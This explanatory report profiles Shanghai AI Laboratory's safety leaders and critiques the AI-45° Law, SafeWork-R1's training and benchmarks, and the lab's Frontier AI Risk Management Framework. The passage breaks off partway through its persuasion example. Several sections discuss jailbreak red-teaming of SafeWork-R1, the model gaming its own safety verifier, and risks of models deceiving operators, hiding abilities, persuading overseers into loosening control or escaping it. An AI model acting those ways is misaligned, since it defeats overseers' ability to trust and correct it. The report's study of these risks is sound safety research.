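# Who leads safety and alignment research at Shanghai AI Laboratory

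## Who directs the safety work at Shanghai AI Laboratory?

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds large AI models and runs one of China's main AI safety groups. Safety research here aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make them act on human values and intentions. The laboratory dates from July 2020, according to the entry *Yu Qiao (乔宇)* in labindex, an independent directory of AI researchers. Its models include InternLM, which works with text, and InternVL, which also works with images. *Profile*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, places the laboratory among China's "New R&D Institutes", research bodies with state support and looser rules than the older academies.

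The first director was Tang Xiao'ou, who also founded the AI company SenseTime and, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023), helped to found the city's AI labs. SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao'ou* (2023) records that he died on 15 December 2023, aged 55, while still director. Zhou Bowen succeeded him in 2024, though the month is uncertain. Zhou's official CV, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, lists him as director and chief scientist from 1 April, while MERICS says he became head in July. The CV is probably more reliable, since July is when Zhou gave his inaugural speech at a large AI conference in Shanghai.

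Zhou directs the safety work in that he runs the institute it belongs to. The roles below him are less well documented. The evidence best supports Shao Jing as the day-to-day leader of the research team, and a conference in Singapore listed Lu Chaochao in April 2025 as "Lead of Safe AI". No public organisation chart shows how those two roles fit together, or who heads the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, the affiliation given on the main safety papers. The laboratory also has an AI Safety Center, whose website lists its aims (safety over a model's whole life, value alignment, the effects of AI agents on society, and policy) but doesn't name a head. It is unclear whether this is the same unit under another name.

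The strongest evidence that someone directs the safety work is an official title from their employer. People's descriptions of their own or a colleague's job are weaker evidence because nobody has to approve them, though they are often accurate. A place in an author list is weaker still. In computer science the last or "corresponding" author has usually supervised the work, which is a fair hint on a paper with eight names but hardly one on the laboratory's big reports. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), on a model trained for safety and capability together, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), on the dangers of existing models, both carry the laboratory's name on the first page and list individual contributions in a later section.

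### Zhou Bowen

Zhou still holds his official title. *Bowen Zhou*, a profile from the research group TsinghuaC3I with figures from August 2026, lists him as director and chief scientist, so nothing points to a change in leadership in 2026.

Before joining the laboratory, he worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, becoming chief scientist of the Watson Group, and then spent four years running the cloud and AI business of the online retailer JD.com. In December 2021 he founded a start-up, Frontis.ai. He is also a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and vice chairman of an AI standards committee under China's industry ministry, which gives him some influence well outside the laboratory.

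Safety is a small part of Zhou's own research. His best-known papers are on language processing, including a 2017 paper on self-attention, the mechanism central to today's language models. Tsinghua University's *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies*, a selected list of his work, includes four papers under safety: a 2023 survey of trustworthy AI, a 2026 study of training models to write software with machine-checkable proofs of correctness, the 2025 risk report, and the paper on the AI-45° Law, his principle that safety and capability should rise together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists Zhou as corresponding author, so the programme's central idea is credited to him in print as well as in public.

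### Shao Jing

Shao calls herself a research scientist on her page and lists no leadership title, though the newest papers there date from 2024. She received her doctorate in 2016 from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where she worked with the Multimedia Laboratory that Tang led.

The evidence that Jing Shao leads comes from people who worked with her. Hu Xuhao, a doctoral student at Fudan University, worked with the laboratory's "AI45 / OpenTrust Team" from October 2023 to October 2025 and describes that work as "Led by Jing Shao". He is well placed to know, since she supervises his doctorate and he was a core contributor to the 2025 risk report. Shao Shuai, an intern from March 2025 to January 2026 who contributed to SafeWork-R1, names her as one of two advisers. If Hu Xuhao's dates are right, Jing Shao's team was already at work while Tang was alive, and Zhou inherited it. The "AI45"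 in the team's name must have been added later, since Zhou announced the law only in July 2024.

Her publications fit the role. Shao sorts them in *Projects* under attack, evaluation, risk analysis and mitigation. The attack papers cover ways to get past a model's safeguards. Her evaluation work includes SALAD-Bench (2024), a large safety test that arranges harms in a hierarchy and comes with a model for judging the answers. A 2025 mitigation paper is about how to stop attacks that build up over many turns of conversation while keeping the model from refusing harmless requests. OASIS, which she lists under risk analysis, simulates social interaction among up to a million AI agents. *Jing Shao*, her author page in a computational linguistics archive, lists a 2026 paper on how easily AI agents fall for persuasion, with her name last, where a supervisor's usually goes.

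### Lu Chaochao

The Singapore title comes from SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), his participant entry for the Singapore Conference on AI. It is the only title in the group that puts the word "lead" next to safety, but it does not prove that Lu runs the whole centre. Participants commonly supply such entries themselves, and "Safe AI" could mean the centre, one team or a line of research. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a report on the same conference, describes him only as a "young scientist" from the laboratory.

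Lu studied under Tang in Hong Kong, then earned a doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge through a joint programme with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. His doctoral supervisors included Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher on causality. Lu has continued to work on causation, including tests of how well models that read text and images reason about cause and effect. He is also second author of the AI-45° paper, whose main technical scheme comes from the theory of causation.

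### Qiao Yu and Hu Xia

Qiao is a senior scientist who co-authors safety papers, but neither of the two biographies that give his post connects it with safety. In 2024 the University of Hong Kong introduced him as a leading scientist at the laboratory and assistant to its director, who had researched computer vision, deep learning and robotics. He was previously a professor and director at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, where he founded an offshoot of Tang's Multimedia Laboratory. Several of Shao's papers list him second to last, just before her. This suggests that he supports the work in a senior role and perhaps supervises it, but not that he heads a safety unit.

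The title "leading scientist" doesn't show whether someone works on safety either. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025) describes leading scientists as people who identify fundamental problems in a field and define what others should work on, and it lists trustworthy AI as one of five areas in which the laboratory was hiring.

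Hu Xia had the same two titles in January 2026, according to *学术报告* (2026), Hefei University of Technology's notice of his lecture there. It is not public whether he replaced Qiao as assistant to the director or whether Zhou has several assistants. Hu was previously a full professor at Rice University in Texas, where he directed the data science centre. He is known for AutoKeras, open-source software that automates the design of machine learning models, and for systems that detect anomalies in data. His Hefei lecture was about helping language models handle long documents efficiently, with uses in health care.

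His link with safety is the laboratory's February 2026 risk analysis report, on which he and Shao are the corresponding authors. Since he is also an assistant to the director, he may well oversee the work on Zhou's behalf, but this is a guess from an author list, and the Hefei biography mentions no safety post.

### Wang Yingchun and Teng Yan

Wang's role is the least clear of the seven. The AI-45° paper lists Wang's affiliation as the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Wang is also last author of a 2024 safety test for models that handle images and of a review of trustworthy computer vision, both of which Teng worked on. These author lists show only that Wang is a senior researcher at the centre.

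Teng describes herself as a research scientist at the safety centre. She has a doctorate from Delft University of Technology and works on value-driven design, alignment and AI governance, so her work is closer to ethics and policy than her colleagues' work is.

Some of the uncertainty may come from how the laboratory works. In July 2026 Fan Jialai and Jiang Haixiao (2026) interviewed Zhou Bowen, identified in the headline as the laboratory's director, for the Shanghai news site The Paper. Zhou said that academic committees led by young researchers were breaking down the usual hierarchy of institute head and director. He said young researchers in each field choose the committee, whose members decide together on research directions, resources and the assessment of results. Rank doesn't always determine who runs a team, and one doctoral student whose idea the laboratory adopted ended up with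 a bigger team than senior researchers had. If safety research is organised this way, it may have no single head. But Zhou was describing his own institution to the press, and the interview doesn't cover how the safety group organises itself.

### The AI-45° Law

The team's papers repeatedly refer to one principle, which Zhou proposed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024. The December paper explains it with a graph of safety against capability, on which a developer who improves both at the same rate moves along a 45-degree line. "Law" is an odd word for this, because it is a rule about what developers ought to do, and Yang and colleagues think almost none of them follow it.

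A system below the line has more capability than safety. Yang and colleagues call this condition "crippled AI" and blame the habit of building a model first and patching its faults later. The red line is farther below, in the lower right of the graph, and marks dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible. These are autonomous replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Yang and colleagues take this list from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists from China and abroad. A yellow line gives early warning before the red line. Models need only basic testing before they reach the yellow line and much stronger assurance after they cross it.

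In Xinhua Silk Road's version of the principle, staying above the line is also a fault. Short-term swings are acceptable, but a long stay on either side "would hinder development and industrial application". The principle is therefore less cautious than it may sound, since a laboratory that held capability still for years while it worked on safety would violate it. The December paper has little about staying above the line and focuses almost entirely on falling below it.

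The main objection is that a 45-degree angle means something only if safety and capability are measured in the same units, and nobody has a common measure for the two. If C is a capability score and S is a safety score, the law requires that ΔS/ΔC = 1. A model that gains ten points on each is exactly on course. But if a harder safety test scores the same improvement as four points, the slope falls to 0.4 and the model is badly off course, though nothing about it has changed. The problem is worse if the scores only rank systems without measuring the distances between them, because anyone can then turn any path on which both scores rise into a straight 45-degree line by stretching one of the axes. Perrier (2025) doesn't discuss the law, but makes the general point in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations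 and scales people choose.

Yang and colleagues do not solve this. They allow some flexibility "within a defined range" but never define the range, and they call for a scientific consensus on where the warning thresholds should lie. The laboratory's practical answer is in *SafeWork-R1*, which plots benchmark scores for safety and capability at successive points in training and treats their joint rise as an example of the law. Using benchmarks makes it possible to draw the graph, but it also makes the slope arbitrary again, because the slope depends on which tests go into each average.

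An older idea could partly repair the 45° rule. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that researchers should improve the ratio of safety to general capabilities. Whether this ratio rises or falls does not depend on the units, because doubling every safety score doubles the ratio both before and after. The 45° rule could similarly require equal percentage growth in safety and general capabilities, which is a 45-degree line on logarithmic axes. By that reading, SafeWork-R1 was far from the required slope, because its safety scores rose by 46.54% on average over the original model and its general scores by 13.45%. A defender could fairly reply that a model starting below the line has to climb more steeply to reach it. The repair still needs scales with a true zero and does not address the choice of tests.

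The 2022 paper also warns that work aimed at a safety metric can end up advancing capabilities, and says safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway. If safety and capability scores rise together, this may therefore show only that more capable models do better on most tests, including safety tests.

The laboratory's risk reports instead set separate red and yellow lines for each danger, so nobody has to compare a unit of safety with a unit of capability. That approach seems sounder, but it leaves the 45-degree line with no real use beyond expressing an attitude.

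### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

The same paper proposes a technical plan for staying near the line on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions about causes on three rungs: what goes with what, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened otherwise. Yang and colleagues base their plan on this ranking, with a layer of safety methods for each rung.

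In the lowest layer, the Approximate Alignment Layer, developers train a model further on examples of good behaviour (supervised fine-tuning) or remove the influence of private or false data (machine unlearning). The next layer up is the Intervenable Layer, in which people or other models can step in. It covers both training on human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings by altering parts of them and watching the result. The eventual aim is for an operator to be able to trace, check and correct every step of a model's reasoning in real time. The top layer is the Reflectable Layer, where a system examines its own decisions, considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently and revises its values accordingly. Most methods for this layer are still research aims.

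Yang and colleagues combine the ladder with five levels of trustworthiness (perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration) and argue that the higher levels depend increasingly on the reflective layer. In late 2024 they placed most models at the perception level. They placed OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at the reasoning level because it checked safety policy while reasoning.

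The ladder works better as a classification than as a theory. Pearl's rungs separate questions by the information needed to answer them, and information from a lower rung is provably insufficient to answer some questions on a higher one. No such result connects fine-tuning with association or human feedback with intervention, so those pairings are analogies. Yang and colleagues present the work as a position paper, report no experiments and leave empirical validation to future work.

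### What Zhou has argued in public

In his 2024 inaugural speech, Zhou called for shifting AI investment towards safety, compared AGI to nuclear fusion and described safety as a global public good. He has since developed this position in statements to different audiences.

In June 2026 he wrote for *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of China's internet regulator, which could act on his advice. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that he argued China should stop treating safety as an afterthought and criticised companies that build models first and add guardrails later. The laboratory's own practice only partly fits this argument. It made SafeWork-R1 by training safety into a finished Alibaba model, which goes deeper than adding an external filter but still adds safety after the model was built.

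In the July 2026 interview with Fan and Jiang, Zhou said people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now prefers to compare them to mountain climbing, where every step up needs firm footing. He said a climber should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still to stay safe. He separated the risks of AI as a tool, such as cyberattacks (though the same skills can repair software), from the risks of AI as a thinking agent, which he likened to a tiger cub that is charming when small but may turn on people once grown. He also recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted the end of radiologists' jobs within five years and later admitted he was wrong. Zhou took this to show that even leading experts misjudge how technology and society interact, which he said is why governance is necessary.

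The climbing image doesn't use a graph, so it avoids the problem with units, but it doesn't show when a climber should turn back. The laboratory's 2025 risk report is stricter. It requires a halt to development, deployment or both for a model in the red zone until its developers have reduced the danger.

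## How does SafeWork-R1 try to build safety into a model?

SafeWork-R1 is a model that reasons over text and images. The laboratory released it in July 2025 to show Zhou's AI-45° Law working in practice. It was built by further training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open Alibaba model, with a staged method called SafeLadder. In his summary of *SafeWork-R1*, Wang Xuhong, one of the project's core leads, contrasts this approach with treating safety as a light filter applied after the reasoning. SafeLadder is meant to help the model detect danger while it reasons.

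*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-written by Lu and Zhou, calls this aim "Make Safe AI". It uses "Make AI Safe" for work on a model that already exists, such as fine-tuning it on human feedback, attacking it to find faults and adding guardrails. The laboratory's safety group, which calls itself AI45Lab online, has made "Make Safe AI" its core technical vision.

SafeWork-R1 began as a finished model, so the label "Make Safe AI" fits it awkwardly. But the label overlaps with "Make AI Safe" anyway. Sun and colleagues divide "Make Safe AI" into five levels, and the first includes fine-tuning on human feedback, which they also give as an example of "Make AI Safe". They cite SafeWork-R1 at the third level, where a model anticipates risks by imitating safe behaviour. That placement is probably fair, and it is rather modest, since the fourth level requires safety mechanisms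 that keep adapting and the fifth requires mathematical proof.

### Who led the project

The contribution statement in *SafeWork-R1* is the most explicit public record of how the safety group divides its work. Zhou was scientific director, responsible for strategy and organisation. Lu was overall technical lead, and Shao and Wang Yingchun were technical co-leads who also coordinated the teams. Teng was one of nine core leads, each responsible for a major workstream. Neither Qiao nor Hu Xia had a leading role.

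Lu therefore ranked above Shao on this project, which complicates the case that Shao leads the research team day to day. Shao could still lead the team, since one person can run a team while another runs a large project that draws on several. The statement covers only SafeWork-R1, but it is better evidence than the Singapore conference listing because it appears in the laboratory's own report and defines each role.

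### The verifiers

Most of SafeLadder is reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A simple rule can score a maths answer, but nobody has such a rule for dangerous advice, so the laboratory trained three verifiers, which are models that score another model's answers.

The safety verifier is a small model from the same Alibaba family. Its training data include 45,000 multimodal samples, mostly pairs of a question and a picture. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the laboratory's InternVL2.5 supplied answers, and human annotators sorted the answers into six classes, including safe refusals, safe answers with a warning, and needless refusals. The team added 20,000 ordinary questions to discourage excessive caution. On the laboratory's own test, the verifier judged 85.69% of answers correctly, compared with 77.85% for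 the best rival, GPT-4.1. On SIUO, a test in which the text and picture are each harmless alone but dangerous together, it scored 88.62%, below eight of the nine other models.

The value verifier is ten times larger. Experts in the humanities and social sciences helped list the more than 70 situations it should cover. GPT-4o then wrote stories in which values conflict, and the team kept 80,000 of 140,000 candidate samples. Each sample has the label "good" or "bad". A good answer to a malicious question must also steer the conversation somewhere constructive. During training, the score is the probability that the verifier gives to the word "good".

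The knowledge verifier is meant to reject lucky guesses. The team gathered about 120,000 questions in ten disciplines and kept those that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered inconsistently. Three other models then answered these questions, and the team labelled each answer as right or wrong and as confident or uncertain, judging confidence by whether repeated attempts agreed. Answers that are both right and confident serve as good examples, and all others, including correct guesses, count as bad ones.

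### SafeLadder step by step

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from solutions with the reasoning written out. Stronger "teacher" models generated many of these solutions. For problems with pictures, the team turned the important visual details into text so that a text-only teacher could solve them. The team then checked the answers with programs or a judging model, removed repetitive reasoning, and balanced the mix of thinking styles.

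In the second stage, M³-RL, the model trains first on general tasks alone, then on safety, values and general tasks together. The laboratory chose this order because models tend to lose what they learned in safety training when harder tasks follow it. It also expected a more capable model to understand delicate requests better. The training set includes harmful questions disguised by swapping synonyms and rearranging sentences, to prepare the model for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

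Each answer in this stage receives a total reward:

R = w₁R(visual focus) + w₂R(helpful) + w₃R(format) + w₄R(task-aware)

The first term rewards attention to the important parts of a picture. The second rewards useful answers to harmless questions and careful answers to risky ones, and the third rewards reasoning given before the answer. The task-aware term covers safety, values, factual accuracy and following instructions. The laboratory keeps the four weights on comparable scales so that no term dominates. Training then compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, makes better-than-average answers more likely, and limits how much the model can change in one update.

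The laboratory illustrates the intended behavior with a snowboarding example. A user asks how to improve balance and control on a snowboard. The text is harmless, but the accompanying picture shows a difficult trick in an urban setting. SafeWork-R1's reasoning mentions the helmet and the setting. Its answer gives tips on stance and practice, recommends protective gear, and warns the user to check that the place is safe and legal. Under the reward formula, the attention to the setting should earn visual reward and the warning should earn task-aware reward, while a flat refusal would presumably lose most of the helpful reward. The answer is sensible, but the laboratory chose the example, which comes from MSSBench, one of the tests on which it reports results.

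Adding the reward terms together is a weakness because a harmful answer can still earn reward for its format and its use of the picture. This makes safety one consideration among several instead of a requirement for every answer.

The third stage, Safe-and-Efficient RL, shortens the model's reasoning. The laboratory had noticed that reasoning models often write harmful material while thinking and then give a safe final answer. For each general question, the method sorts the model's sampled answers by length. Each answer in the longer half loses ½α times its own reward, and each in the shorter half gains ½α times the longer half's average reward. With α at 0.05, a long answer with a reward of 1 loses only 0.025. The scoring of safety and value questions doesn't change, yet in one of the project's few controlled comparisons, the laboratory found that models trained for efficiency did better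 on safety and value benchmarks than models that weren't. A possible drawback is that shorter reasoning gives an overseer less to read.

In the last stage, Deliberative Search RL, the model can think, search the web or read a page, and it updates its confidence after each action. Training rewards accuracy but sets a floor of 0.9 on reliability, the match between confidence and correctness. When reliability drops below that floor, training automatically gives it more weight. On four search benchmarks, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%, and accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but confidently wrong 46% of the time. The drop in confident errors may be the project's most useful result, and it raises the question of why the laboratory didn't set a similar floor for safety in the second stage.

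Besides training, the laboratory offers the option of using separate scoring models to guide SafeWork-R1 while it writes. They choose the best of four continuations at each step, giving safety more weight when a request looks harmful. On 1,000 internal safety prompts, this raised the score from 77.1 to 93.8. This large gain came from outside the model, although SafeWork-R1 is promoted for its built-in safety. Users can also edit the model's reasoning. When the same question came up again, the model was over 90% accurate with the corrected reasoning, compared with about 60% when it received the full dialogue.

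### How much did the scores improve?

The table gives the main scores from *SafeWork-R1*, in per cent. The rivals are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with pictures | 70.4 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MSSBench | Questions whose risk depends on the picture | 53.8 | 74.8 | 70.5 |
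| SIUO | Harmless parts that are dangerous together | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| XSTest-Safe | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAMES | Adversarial Chinese questions about values | 39.1 | 65.3 | 38.1 |
| Average of five general tests | Reasoning, mathematics and exam questions | 61.2 | 68.9 | 84.2 |

The headline average gains, 46.54% on safety and 13.45% on seven general benchmarks, must be relative, because SIUO is the only safety test in the table that rose by more than 27 percentage points. The average of the first four tests rose by 25.8 points, from 63.4 to 89.2, which is a 41% increase. Averaging the four tests' relative gains instead gives 54%, largely because SIUO started so low. The other three tests had an average relative gain of 26%. The general scores in the table rose by 7.7 points, or about 13%.

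SafeWork-R1 got better at hard reasoning, but its score on IFEval, a general test of whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The laboratory describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because the loss of 11.4 points is bigger than the gain on four of the five general tests in the table's average.

SafeWork-R1 does not seem to refuse too much. It improved by eight points on XSTest-Safe, which measures how often a model helps with harmless requests that sound alarming. The scoring is lenient because only a full refusal counts as a failure, but the safety gains on the other tests can't have come from refusing everything.

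### Attacks and human judges

The laboratory red-teamed SafeWork-R1, using about 30 fixed jailbreak methods and automated attacks to find weaknesses in the model. SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses to 95.42% of single-message attacks, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 95.70%. For attacks spread over several messages, its rate was 90.24%, compared with 81.02% for Claude and 60.62% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

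The laboratory scored these tests with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. This kind of training teaches a model whatever earns high scores from the verifier, including ways of writing that the verifier wrongly rates as safe. Laboratory staff found signs of this when they read some of the conversations. SafeWork-R1 added more warnings than other models did, and when its answers contained harmful content, the verifier's scores did not reflect how harmful they were. The 90.24% figure is probably too high, and the comparison with Claude probably favours SafeWork-R1, because Claude was not trained against this verifier.

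The laboratory also recruited 243 people to talk with five models in random order, and kept 237 valid samples. Participants chose a topic from a few cases from safety and value benchmarks, exchanged at least five turns with each model and filled in a questionnaire. The laboratory concluded that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading models and better in some respects on safety, values and knowledge. It based this partly on several differences not being statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the models are equal, because a study can miss a real difference.

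Its claim that SafeWork-R1 never deceives is even weaker, because it is based on software that analyses word use and communication style. That software can't detect whether a fluent statement is false or whether a model has hidden something.

### The "safety aha moment"

The laboratory uses the phrase "safety aha moments" for points in the reasoning where the model seems to recognize that something is dangerous. Researchers looked for them by measuring how much the model's internal state revealed about a safe reference answer, a quantity called mutual information. This quantity jumped at certain words, including "remember", "avoid" and "legal". Training for safety and efficiency made such words more common at the jumps, and the efficiency training made words like "however" rarer.

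This shows that some information about a safe answer is concentrated at particular words, but not that the model has an insight there or that the jumps cause safer behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and the safety verifier selected them, so they probably contain a lot of standard warning language. An internal state that is about to produce a warning will resemble them. The word counts also come from a model a tenth the size of the main one. A better test would be to suppress the internal signal at those words and check whether the answers become more dangerous.

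### Do safety and capability really rise together?

The laboratory's graph shows safety and capability scores rising together across checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. This is some evidence against the common view that safety training must make a model less capable. But it can't show that each kind of progress helps the other, as the term "co-evolution" suggests, because training on a mixture of safety and maths problems could raise both scores even if neither affected the other.

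The SafeWork-R1 paper does not compare its model with one that had the same reasoning training but no safety training. SafeWork-R1's higher reasoning scores probably come from the teachers' worked solutions and practice on general tasks. If the model without safety training scored 75 on the general tests where SafeWork-R1 scores 68.9, safety training would have lowered the score, and a comparison with the original Qwen model would not show this.

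The laboratory built a second version of SafeWork-R1 on its own InternVL3-78B. Its SIUO score rose from 44.2 to 86.3, while its scores on MMMU and MathVista, two general tests with pictures, rose by less than half a point. Greater capability alone therefore does not explain the higher safety score. But the term "co-evolution" seems to overstate how much capability improved alongside safety, at least on those two tests.

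The tests may not measure the right dangers. The safety benchmarks here mostly test whether a model handles a risky request well, whereas the red lines of Yang and colleagues concern dangers such as deception and power-seeking. A model could score highly on all of these benchmarks and still deceive its operators when it had a reason to, so the vertical axis of the graph leaves out much of what the law is supposed to prevent. The laboratory examines some of those dangers in its separate risk analysis reports.

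The training data are also close to the tests. The laboratory chose the safety verifier's 10 main risk categories and 400 subcategories while "ensuring consistency between the generated data and evaluation benchmarks". This makes the tests less novel for the model, but it does not mean that test questions leaked into training. People at the laboratory also helped write some of the tests: Qiao and Yang Chao, a lead on SafeWork-R1, worked on MM-SafetyBench, and Teng worked on FLAMES.

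Results from a third version, a text-only model built on a DeepSeek model, suggest that the training carries over to some other tests. Harmful responses fell from 21.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 62.0% to 0.2% on StrongReject. But those tests consist largely of openly harmful requests, and subtler dangers may be harder to handle. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested three existing safety-training methods, including MIS from Shao and colleagues, on everyday situations where a model has to combine small clues from text and pictures. The gains were small, and only one method helped every model. SafeLadder was not tested and might do better, but good scores on familiar safety tests are weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar dangers.

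### Later models and outside tests

SafeWork-R1's lead over its rivals is now only of historical interest. By January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) already covered successors to several of the 2025 models, including Alibaba's. The laboratory's model card for *SafeWork-R1* lists the main model and three variants, all built on older base models, and the laboratory does not seem to have released a successor to SafeWork-R1.

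No independent evaluation of SafeWork-R1 seems to be public either. Anyone with enough computing power could run one, because the laboratory released the model's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They could use *DeepSight* (2026), an open-source toolkit that combines safety tests with diagnosis of a model's inner workings.

An outside test would help because safety scores depend heavily on the test set. The laboratory found a safety score of 63.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B across four benchmarks, while *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), a paper on a different model trained to reason about safety, reports 46.64 across six. The paper's own model has only 7 billion parameters but scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This supports the general idea of training safety into the reasoning, but not SafeLadder in particular.

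Jailbreak scores are just as hard to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 points. The increase in the benchmark's previous version was 19.8 points, but its developers warn against reading the difference as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. Comparing SafeWork-R1's 90.24% with other developers' figures requires the same caution.

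### Can safety keep up as models improve?

SafeWork-R1 received its safety training once, but attackers keep inventing new methods. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a system that continues to learn about safety throughout its use, much as an immune system learns from infections. A fast model would filter inputs and outputs, a slower one would reason about hard cases, and a "safety wind tunnel" would attack both and check their responses. This design brings filters back as part of "Make Safe AI". The same team presented the proposal under a new title at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference (Sun, Wang and colleagues, *Position*).

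The 2025 paper includes a short proof that such a system would stay safe. Let M be the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. The proof assumes that developers can build some system A₀ within M, and that they have an update process that turns any system within M into a new one that is also within M. By induction, every later system is then safe.

The proof is valid, but the hard part is establishing its two hypotheses, and nobody has shown that either holds. SafeWork-R1 doesn't meet the first if M requires resistance to jailbreaks, since nearly one in ten of the longer attacks succeeded by the laboratory's own count. The second has to hold for every update, because even if each had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance of getting through 100 updates without a failure would be about 37%.

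Sun and colleagues do plan for failures. They say a system that crosses a red line should halt, and its developers should rebuild it from earlier versions they trust. This works only if someone notices the failure while it can still be reversed, but SafeWork-R1's verifier underrated harm that people found by reading the conversations.

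## What does the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework require, and what did its tests find?

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guideline on how developers of general-purpose AI models should find, measure and control risks to public health, national security or the stability of society. The laboratory released version 1.0 in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from such models.

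### Concordia AI and Brian Tse

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. The organisation hosts safety forums, runs its own tests of AI models and reports in English on Chinese AI policy. Its link with the laboratory is older than the Framework, since Zhou took part in a forum Concordia AI hosted in July 2024.

Tse signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, shortly before the conference where Zhou presented the Framework. Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and research scientists from the laboratory also signed. The signatories warned that future systems may deceive people and escape human control. They called for global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, safety assurances from developers, and research into AI that is safe by design. This goes further than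 the Framework, which sets lines for a developer to apply to its own models, with no outside body to check them.

The laboratory and Concordia AI share credit for writing the Framework. The first risk analysis report, which applies the Framework to existing models, is mainly the laboratory's work, though Concordia AI says its technical staff contributed. The 97-page report has 36 authors. Version 1.5, which covers the second round of tests, has 21 authors, all listed under the laboratory, with Liu Dongrui, Yu Yi and Zhang Jie as co-leads.

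### Four kinds of risk and six stages

The Framework sorts risks by where the threat comes from. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, lists four domains:

- Misuse: malicious people use a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control: a model tends to undermine human control, or people gradually give up their oversight of it.
- Accident: an operator makes a mistake or a model misjudges a situation, and in critical infrastructure one failure sets off others.
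- Systemic risk: AI spreads faster than economic and social institutions can adapt, which can cause harm even if no single model is dangerous.

Sorting risks by source makes sense because the remedies differ. For example, blocking malicious users doesn't stop a model from hiding its abilities. But one ability can fall under several domains. A persuasive model could help a fraudster or convince its operators to give it more freedom.

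A developer works through six stages, which AI45Lab's *Publications* lists as identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. In ordinary risk management, analysis estimates how large a risk is, and evaluation compares that estimate with a threshold to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A developer worried about cyberattacks, for example, would describe the danger, set a threshold, test the model, compare the result with the threshold and add safeguards where necessary. Governance covers who is responsible for this process and how often they repeat it. AI45Lab recommends periodic re-evaluation, since a result for one model does not carry over to its successor.

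### How a model ends up in a zone

E-T-C analysis describes how a particular harm could come about. E is the deployment environment, such as a chat window or a company's network. T is the threat source, and C is the enabling capability, the skill the harm requires. A threat arises from the combination of all three, so a developer can reduce it by changing any of them. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is less dangerous if it has no internet access and only vetted users.

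The analysis also supplies the thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete scenarios that could contribute to them. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual but should keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must halt development or release until the developer itself judges that it has reduced the risk enough to resume.

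These rules depend on the developer still controlling the model. Of the 18 models in the first report, 13 are open, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers can't withdraw downloaded copies or control how people deploy them. For open models, the zones are therefore useful mainly before release, but the laboratory tested models that had already been released.

None of the 18 models was the laboratory's own, nor were any of the 13 in version 1.5. So the two reports show how the laboratory rates other developers' models, but not whether it has ever changed its own plans because of a yellow result.

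### One risk from start to finish

For persuasion and manipulation, the environment is a conversation. The threat source might be a person who uses a chatbot to run a scam or spread propaganda, and the enabling capability is skill at changing people's minds.

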